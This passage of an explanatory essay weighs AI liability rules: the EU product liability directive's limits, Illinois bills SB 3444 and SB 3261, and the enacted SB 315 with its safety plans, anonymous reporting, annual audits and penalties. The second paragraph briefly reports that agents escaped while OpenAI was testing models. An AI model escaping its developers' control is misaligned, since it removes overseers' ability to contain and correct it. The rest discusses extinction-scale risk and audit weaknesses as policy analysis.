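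That last rule is a sensible response to a company that hides its records, but it can't produce records of tests the company never ran. The directive also gives makers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may exclude this defence. If an AI system misbehaves in a way nobody had seen before, the defence could bring back much of the argument over fault.

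The directive is designed for consumers and would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, and the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing models it was not supplying to anyone. The directive also does not provide for punitive damages. It may lead to better chatbots and safer household robots, but it gives a developer very little reason to worry about a catastrophe larger than its assets, and no reason to worry about extinction.

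### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, telling Fortune (2026) that a good transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. SB 3261 is mainly about disclosure, so it doesn't settle how careless a developer must be to be held liable.

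Neither bill has got far. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that OpenAI's bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, and FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists no votes on the other. Both will lapse when the state's current legislature ends in January 2027, unless it acts on them first.

Illinois instead passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Large frontier developers must explain publicly how they deal with the risks of their models. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and send summaries of these reports to their directors every quarter. From 2028 they must pay for an independent audit every year. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require such audits, according to Davis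 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An amendment clarified that SB 315 creates no new civil liability, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, the Daily Herald reported. SB 315 does the least of these measures for people who want to sue, but it is the only one that clearly applies to a risk of extinction. An auditor can find that a developer has ignored its own safety plan before any catastrophe occurs, and the state can impose a penalty without showing that anyone was hurt.

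The penalty is small for companies of this size. If a developer saved $50 million by skipping a step that the law required, it would still save money overall unless the court counted at least 17 violations. Bad publicity and worried investors might matter more to the developer than the penalty.

The technology trade group TechNet pointed to another weakness of the audits when it opposed the requirement. It complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments because there are no national standards for AI safety. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to judge whether those tests would catch a system capable of killing everyone. A company that faithfully followed a bad plan could therefore pass a compliance audit. A regulator with its own technical staff could challenge the plan itself, but it would need people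 who understand these systems as well as the developers do, and most such people already work for the developers.
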